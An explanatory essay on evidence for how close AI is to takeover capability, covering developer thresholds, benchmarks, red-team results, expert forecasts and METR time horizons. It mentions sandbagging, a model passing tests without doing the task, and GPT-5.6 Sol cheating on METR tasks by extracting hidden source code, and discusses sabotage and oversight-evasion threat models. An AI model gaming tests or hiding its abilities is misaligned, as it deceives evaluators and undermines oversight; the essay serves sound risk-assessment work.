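# Expert Judgment, Benchmarks and Red-Team Results as Evidence of How Close AI Is to Takeover Capability

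## Thresholds and kinds of evidence

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot win it back. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models plan for dangers on this scale, and for others such as AI help with biological weapons. Their published policies name levels of ability at which they will, or should, adopt stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023. European and Californian law now also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks. These policies and laws depend on someone judging how capable a model is and how far it is from the relevant level.

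Takeover capability is the set of abilities that would let AI systems gain lasting control against human resistance, whether or not they would try. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up capability and motive. Whether a model has this capability depends on how strong human defences are and how much work people have handed to AI, so a model that could defeat today's defences might fail against better ones. The definition also covers what systems could do together, since a developer can run many copies of one model at once.

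### Four quantities

People who disagree about how close AI is to takeover are often estimating different things:

- whether a model is above the threshold now;
- how long it will be until some model is;
- whether a model with the ability would use it (its propensity);
- how likely catastrophe is if it did.

In November 2026, Anthropic made two statements about its threshold for automated AI research that seemed to conflict. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document of test results that accompanies a release), dated November 9, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later, in an amended prospectus for investors, it wrote that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the two documents and finds that both can be true. The card concerns a single model, while the company based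 the statement in the prospectus on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The prospectus statement was therefore a forecast, although the word "met" makes it read like a measurement.

Propensity needs separate evidence, because a model may be able to sabotage its developer's work and never do it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues separately for three claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The second is that severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, across most of what it does) is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. The third is that its safeguards would probably mitigate much of the harm if the company were wrong. These claims concern ability, propensity and consequences respectively, and any one of them could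 be false even if the other two were true.

An estimate of risk can change even when capability has not. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It kept its assessment of the risk from automated AI research at "low" and found that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends.

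METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but still thinks it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A formula ties the quantities together. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a version that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed for harmful scenarios in general. Rewritten for takeover, with the vertical bar meaning "given that", it is:

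P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(uses the ability | able) × P(catastrophe | uses it)

An analyst who is more confident that a model is above the threshold can still estimate a lower risk. In a hypothetical example, one analyst sees a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold, a 2% chance that it would then use the ability and a 25% chance that catastrophe would follow. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.15%. A second analyst is 90% sure that the model is above the threshold but sees only a 0.2% chance that it would use the ability, and agrees about the chance of catastrophe. The second analyst's risk estimate is 0.045%, less than a third of the first's.

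The middle term is conditional on the model having the ability, which is easy to neglect. Observations of good behaviour come from existing models, and if those models lack the ability, the observations don't directly show how a model that has it would behave. Anthropic concedes something close to this in the August report, where it lists among the limitations of its argument that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The first term depends on time, so it becomes the probability that some model has crossed the threshold by a given date. That probability can only rise as the date moves later, say from 5% today to 40% two years from now.

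### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt are required. A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm that must not be exceeded. Murray and colleagues illustrate risk thresholds with an example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft-years. The rule limits how often an outcome may happen rather than what an aircraft can do.

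Murray and colleagues observe that in 2025 the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for capabilities but not for risk. California's SB 53 sets part of a risk threshold, because it specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as concerning risks that could "plausibly" contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

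The type of threshold can change the decision, as the two analysts above show. Under a risk threshold of one in a thousand, the first would stop (at 1.5 in a thousand) and the second would continue (at 0.45 in a thousand). Under a capability threshold that applies once a model is more likely than not to have the ability, the first would continue and the second would stop.

There is still a fair case for capability thresholds. Aviation engineers have long records of flights and failures, while Murray and colleagues note how little data exists on harm directly traceable to AI. A developer can test an ability before any harm occurs and treat the result as an early warning. However, crossing a threshold doesn't show how large the danger is. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses the system, against what defences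 and in what setting.

### How the frameworks word them

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two relate most closely to takeover.

Anthropic calls one of its thresholds "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Such systems meet the threshold if they could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic adds the condition "if directed toward this goal", so the threshold concerns ability rather than propensity. But it also depends on deployment, which determines how much people rely on a model and what it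 can access. The same model could fall below the threshold in a company that used it to draft emails and above it in one that let it train its successor. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of later models or the evidence about their safety.

The other threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains", applies for now to research on AI itself. A developer can meet it in either of two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or the pace of progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires that:

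- the company observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and at double the fastest extended rate it has seen without them (over at least three model generations);
- automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

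"Double the rate" here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold. Two such years bring 9 × 9 growth, so the doubled rate is 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold. Anthropic (2026) rewrote this passage in April after readers pointed out that the earlier text could equally have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which is different and probably easier to achieve.

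The clearer text still leaves hard cases. Anthropic wrote publicly in August that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that the factor was 1.97. Both statements can be correct. In the example just given, a factor of 1.97 would mean roughly 76-fold progress in a year and a factor of 2 would mean 81-fold, and nobody measures AI progress finely enough to be confident of the difference. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but that figure can mislead because the policy uses a different baseline and also takes into account what caused the change.

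The words "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met in November based on a forecast. Allowing forecasts makes sense because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot examine the forecasts, as Zinner points out. The policy also doesn't list the tests that would settle the matter, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide.

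OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That version lists long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards only as research categories, without levels.

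The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise has levels for accelerating and for fully automating AI research. It also describes levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first of these when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This is the closest of all these company thresholds to takeover capability.

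The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is a category of risk, not a level of ability, and it is broader than takeover because people could lose the ability to shut down a model that has gained little power.

None of these texts sets a threshold for takeover itself. Their thresholds are proxies, and they measure different things. Automated AI research is mainly evidence about timing, since Anthropic's stated worry is that it could make every other threat develop very quickly. The sabotage and oversight thresholds tell us more about what a model could do now, but a model that can sabotage a safety test might still be nowhere near able to hold power against governments, so it takes further argument to get from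 these thresholds to takeover capability. Companies also revise these texts often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the 2025 wordings of OpenAI and Google DeepMind need checking against the latest release before anyone relies on them.

### Three kinds of evidence

The first kind of evidence is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The testers observed which tasks the model completed under their conditions, but they had to infer whether it could automate research projects lasting weeks. They thought it probably could not do so fully and reliably. They based this partly on background trends and information from Anthropic, because the tasks alone could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

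That failure is similar to saturation, which occurs when leading models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. METR's task set was not quite saturated. Mythos 5 still sometimes failed by misreading nuanced instructions, and it generally did better than an early version of its predecessor. The tasks could therefore still be used to rank models, but not to find the limit of a model's ability, which is what matters for a threshold.

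In a red-team test, people or AI agents try to make a system show a dangerous ability or behaviour. Anthropic reported in its September system card that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way round the model's safeguards, for Claude Fable 5.1. Particular searchers, with the time and skill they had, did not find one. Inferring from this that none exists is much less certain than inferring from a successful attack that one does, because a single working jailbreak settles the question. Uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help, also require an inference, from the difference measured in the trial to the difference AI help makes outside it.

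The third kind of evidence is expert judgment, where only an opinion is observed directly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded on November 6 from METR's public findings that Anthropic's acceleration threshold "has already been crossed". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not been crossed by July 15. The difference may be partly due to the four months between those dates, and partly due to access, since Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and much of it was open to several plausible readings anyway.

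Developers rely more on such judgment as they run out of informative tests. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, it acknowledged that reaching that conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Whether an expert's opinion deserves weight depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events, about ten should happen. There is no such series of outcomes for AI takeover, so analysts have to check experts' calibration on other questions and hope that it carries over. Even this is impossible when experts give only verbal grades, because nobody can score "low" or "somewhat likely" against events until someone attaches numbers. Murray and colleagues make the same complaint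 about risk assessments that predict a "significant" increase.

"Elicitation" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities or ranges and combining them. Murray and colleagues, for instance, ask for a most likely value and an interval around it. Capability elicitation means drawing out an AI model's best performance in a test. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic capability elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers and taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Poor capability elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while poor expert elicitation can bias an estimate in either direction.

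Evaluators already mix these sources. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drew on a test task, a questionnaire that Anthropic answered and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It judged, with stated uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. How much weight each source deserved was also a matter of judgment. Jackson and colleagues examined the general problem in a workshop of 22 experts. They sort the data differently, into experimental results, historical records of incidents and expert estimates, and point out that these sources are not independent, since experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or incidents. They think it will be desirable to combine all three, but conclude that principled ways of selecting and aggregating them "remain an open problem".

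## Writing questions that evidence can answer

Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Readers could take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 40%, and "the very near term" to mean six months or five years. If nothing has happened by 2028, nobody will be able to tell whether Christiano was wrong. A warning can be useful without being testable, but an analyst who wants to use test results to assess it first has to turn it into questions that evidence can answer.

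### Breaking the ability into parts

Testers can start by dividing takeover capability into abilities they can examine separately. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which the philosopher wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists means by which AI systems might gain power, including hacking, money, computing power, human labour, social influence and new technology. This list and his definition of the systems that worry him together cover five main components: automating AI research, acquiring resources and surviving without human help, large-scale cyber operations, persuasion, and strategic planning.

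Planning and resources look necessary for takeover. An AI could not keep control without some source of computing power and energy. Planning is part of Carlsmith's definition of APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power (advanced capability), make and carry out plans (agentic planning), and understand reasonably well what gaining or keeping power would achieve (strategic awareness). He allows that systems without all three properties might also seek power, so treating planning as necessary is a judgment about the most likely route, not a logical requirement.

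The other components can partly replace one another. A system that cannot hack into a data centre might rent one with money it has earned, or persuade someone else to rent it. If it has no robots, it might pay, deceive or threaten people into doing physical work, so it could manage without full independence from humans. It might not need to automate AI research either, if human researchers have already made it strong enough. A rough version of the structure is:

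able = plans AND (hacks OR earns OR persuades) AND (runs machines OR directs people) AND withstands opposition

Because of the ORs, a model's failure at hacking is much weaker evidence against takeover capability than a failure at planning would be. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of getting enough computing power by each of three routes. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the same obstacle would block all three, the chance is still 20%. An analyst who asks about each route separately could hear "probably not" three times when the chance that at least one works is about even. Because of the last term, a question also has to name the defences. Carlsmith points out that a system's hacking ability matters relative to the security of its own time.

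Analysts often use automated AI research as an early proxy for takeover capability because it could improve all the other relevant abilities at once, though takeover may not require it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Some forecasters also measure progress toward automated AI research indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* uses scores on hard coding tasks as an indicator of AI's potential to speed up its own development.

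Every step in that chain is an inference. The research group Epoch AI notes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that large gains on benchmarks may or may not lead to broader effects. Carlsmith writes that a system trying to improve itself may need computing power, data and slow experiments, and that feedback loops can peter out. He also thinks serious risks could arise without any such loop. A "no" on automated research is therefore only weak reassurance about takeover, though a "yes" would be a strong reason to expect the other components sooner.

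### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith also assigned probabilities to six steps that end in existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The steps cover more than capability, since they include whether people would build capable AI systems and whether those systems would seek power.

Twelve reviewers gave figures, and Ben Garfinkel's and Daniel Kokotajlo's were among the furthest apart. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) about the same steps. They answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the medians of their final forecasts.

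| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
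| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 65% |

Carlsmith published his 5% estimate in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. His reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%, with a median of about 3%.

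The table is most useful for locating disagreements. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and far more optimistic about the last three. Their total was lower, 1% to his 5%, mainly because they expected people to contain the damage. The totals alone couldn't show whether they expected that or doubted the technology would arrive. Evidence about how quickly AI is improving would do little to settle this disagreement, but evidence about how well defenders cope with misbehaving systems might help a lot.

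No test could settle the sixth step, because it concerns how bad a future without human control would be, which Carlsmith regards as largely a matter of ethics. An analyst of takeover capability can stop after the fifth step. The superforecasters' figures for the first five steps multiply to about 0.5%.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument differently, with separate claims about goal-directedness (whether a system pursues goals consistently over long periods) and situational awareness (whether it knows that it is an AI system and knows whether it is in training or in use). Testers can look for both in existing models, which they can't do for "strong incentives".

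### The objection to long chains

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps may make the final estimate too low regardless of the facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith describes three ways it could happen. First, people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If a forecaster never goes above 80%, the estimate cannot exceed 26% for six steps or 11% for ten. Second, when people judge a later step, they may not fully take into account that the earlier steps have happened. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning, something worse would be more likely than it seems today. Third, the conclusion could be true even if some steps were false, which makes the product a lower bound.

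The estimate also depends on whether the chain of steps leads to takeover or to survival. Nate Soares, one of the reviewers, argued that survival also requires many things to go right. If it takes six, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 26%, so the same way of estimating now gives a pessimistic answer.

Two columns in the table fit the objection. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, and the superforecasters' overall figure is five times the product of their steps. The superforecasters' gap could also arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 20% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and these medians multiply to 4%, but the three forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, which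 have a median of 18%.

Carlsmith replies that a direct estimate has its own bias, since it can hide how many things must all be true. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepts that the fallacy is a concern but doesn't think the solution is to give up decomposition. He also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This check is weak, as he more or less admits, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better check would randomly assign people the long or the short version.

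In the meantime, an analyst can ask each expert to estimate each step and the total separately, and then ask about any gap between the total and what the steps imply. The superforecasters' survey included a question of this kind.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

An expert who says 50% may be confident that the figure is close to 50%, or may have no idea. The difference matters once probabilities are multiplied. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and for each one the expert thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and single numbers would give 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the uncertainties are independent, the possible results are:

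- 72.9%, with a chance of 1 in 8;
- 8.1%, with a chance of 3 in 8;
- 0.9%, with a chance of 3 in 8;
- 0.1%, with a chance of 1 in 8.

The average is still 12.5%, but most of it comes from the one case in eight where everything is likely to go wrong. In half the cases, the risk is below 1%. Someone making a decision based on expected harm uses the average, while someone deciding what to investigate next needs the spread, because it shows how much they could gain by finding out which case is real.

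If the uncertainties are correlated, even the average changes. Suppose all three steps are at 90% or all three are at 10%, with equal chance, perhaps because each depends on how hard AI systems are to control. The probability of completing all three is then either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the average is 36.5%, almost three times as high as if the steps varied independently. So an analyst who collects ranges also has to ask what would make several of them wrong at once.

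Carlsmith's overall estimate varied from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low and high values for every step. Sampling from distributions narrowed the range somewhat, but he warned that this method missed some correlations. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### How finely to divide

When Murray and colleagues at SaferAI modelled cyberattacks, they had to decide how finely to divide each attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and show which part of an attack drives the risk. Benchmarks usually measure narrow abilities, so a narrow step can also correspond to a single benchmark.

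But dividing a step can make the estimate worse. An expert asked whether a state-backed attacker will get into a network can draw on knowledge of how such attempts have turned out, including those that succeeded by a route nobody thought to list. If the modeller asks about specific routes instead, the estimate omits any route that isn't on the list. Experts who answer narrow questions may also picture different attacks, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen. Each extra step also takes more of the experts' time.

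Murray and colleagues divide an attack into smaller and smaller steps until an expert could estimate each one. They leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't required, steps that fail for the same reasons as an earlier one, and steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. They don't split a step if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

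That last rule is hard to apply to takeover, which has no record of successes and failures. For acquiring resources, a reasonable compromise is to ask experts a broad question, such as whether a model could obtain a million dollars' worth of computing power within a month by any means. The experts would also receive results from narrow tests of fraud or hacking as evidence. The broad question covers routes that nobody has listed, and the experts can say in advance which test results would change their answer.

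### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In 2023, with 2,778 respondents, it asked when unaided machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, and separately when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should not be 69 years later. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years.

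Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations, since AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, says the group assigns question variants at random. One possible cause is that the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have taken "automatable" to mean that employers had actually automated the work, or may have thought of physical labour only when asked about occupations. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* considers several explanations and finds none completely satisfactory. It also notes signs that most AI researchers don't have clear and consistent predictions. Pooling the two sets of answers gives 2073, which isn't an estimate for either question.

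Analysts' choices affect these dates too. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each set of three and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three different ways, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, lists significant framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results when the *FAQ* appeared.

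The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument had similar trouble with definitions. One gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. As a group, they put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 80%, but the chance of artificial general intelligence by then at 40%. Carlsmith says the two forecasts are technically compatible because the definitions differ, though he is unsure whether that justifies so large a gap.

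More recent surveys ask more specific questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and forecasters what accuracy the best AI models would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Anyone can check these forecasts against published scores. Results released after the survey closed suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

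A question also needs a rule for settling it, and a poor rule can change what the answer means. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched events. A forecaster could expect 23% of the panel to say so and still be sure that those colleagues would be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

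### A question rewritten

Suppose a board member asks, "Is AI close to automating AI research?" A version that evidence could answer might read:

> By December 31, 2027, will any AI model complete at least 32 of 40 machine-learning research projects that are new to it? Each project took a skilled researcher about two weeks. The model gets one attempt at each project, with running costs of at most $50,000. It has the same software, computing power and internet access as the researcher, and no human help after the written brief. Three judges who do not work for the developer compare the two sets of results without knowing which is the model's. A project counts as complete if two or more judges rate the model's work at least as good as the researcher's. If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the question is void.

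The budget assumes that two weeks of a researcher's time costs $10,000 and uses the factor of five from Anthropic's definition of "competitive cost". The large number of projects limits the role of luck. With ten projects and a pass mark of eight, a model with a 60% chance of success on each project would pass about one time in six. With 40 projects and a pass mark of 32, it would pass less than 1% of the time.

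The tools and instructions matter because small changes in them can have large effects on a model's results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. If the question didn't specify the tools and instructions, two honest testers could report opposite answers about the same model.

Without the rule that voids the question if the test isn't run, "no" could mean either that models failed or that nobody tried. The test might not be run, since 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed about automated AI research expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use. But the rule also makes forecasts conditional on the test taking place, and developers may agree to it only when they expect to pass. These forecasts will therefore tend to be higher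 than forecasts for AI models in general.

Passing the test would not show that a model could replace a company's whole research staff, so experts need a second question that connects the test result to that outcome. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine a model that succeeds at a given benchmark task more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate how likely some real-world event would be if people had that model. Here the question would be, "If a model passes this test, what is the chance that it could replace all the research staff of a leading AI company at no more than five times the cost?" The experts should also estimate that chance if every model fails.

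Suppose an expert thinks a model has a 30% chance of passing by the deadline, assuming the test takes place. If one passes, the expert sees a 40% chance that some model could replace the staff, and if none does, a 5% chance. The expert's estimate today that some model could replace the staff is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5%. The test result will move that estimate to 40% or 5%. If the estimate would stay near 15% either way, the test isn't worth running and the board needs a different question.

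## Reading benchmark scores

Few boards will have a purpose-built test when they need an answer, so analysts mostly work from published benchmark scores. A score shows how often a model succeeded at specific tasks with a given set of tools and a given budget. Any claim about what the model could do on other tasks or under other conditions needs further assumptions.

A low score supports the conclusion that a model is not yet able only if the testers drew out its full ability and the test was easier than the real task. Settings alone can change a score substantially. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 elementary questions. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55% correctly at its minimal reasoning setting and 84% at its high one. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and changing the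 settings may not fix that.

It's also hard to know what counts as easier, because people and models struggle with different things. Kelly and colleagues compared accuracy across 19 categories of question and found a negative correlation (−0.64) between people's accuracy and models'. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects in pictures. A model that miscounts objects could still be expert at hacking, so its mistake is evidence against takeover capability only if a takeover would require that skill.

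A model that scores high on a benchmark may still fail at similar work outside the test, perhaps because that work is messier, the test answers had leaked into its training data, or it found a way to pass without doing the task.

### Time horizons

A score of 60% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure in more familiar units, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR chose task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps.

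The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
2. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's value.
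3. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If β is 0.6, which roughly matches METR's results for that model, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, so a quoted horizon can't be interpreted without its success rate.

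A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate applies across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors who were timed were new to each task, so their times are closer to a freelancer's than to those of an employee who knows the project.

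Time horizons have grown quickly. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives that model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, about twice the best figure in April.

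### When the hard tasks run out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, and none takes more than 30 hours. When METR introduced the set in January, it already acknowledged that the set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete (METR, 2026).

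When a model succeeds at many of the longest tasks, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and its results on short tasks affect the estimate too much. METR showed this by recalculating Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was better. The model had actually failed a few of these easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

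METR also estimated how much other sources of error matter:

- The choice of tasks often makes a difference of a factor of two in either direction.
- Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
- Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

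These corrections mostly lower the 50% horizon, but other corrections raise it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took into account people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, and got horizons 28–47% longer. Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion, which is that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

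Cheating can matter more than any of this. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure (95% interval 5 to 40 hours);
- 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts (13 to 11,400 hours);
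- over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring software skill, but an analyst interested in takeover should also record it separately, because finding ways around a test's restrictions is also an ability.

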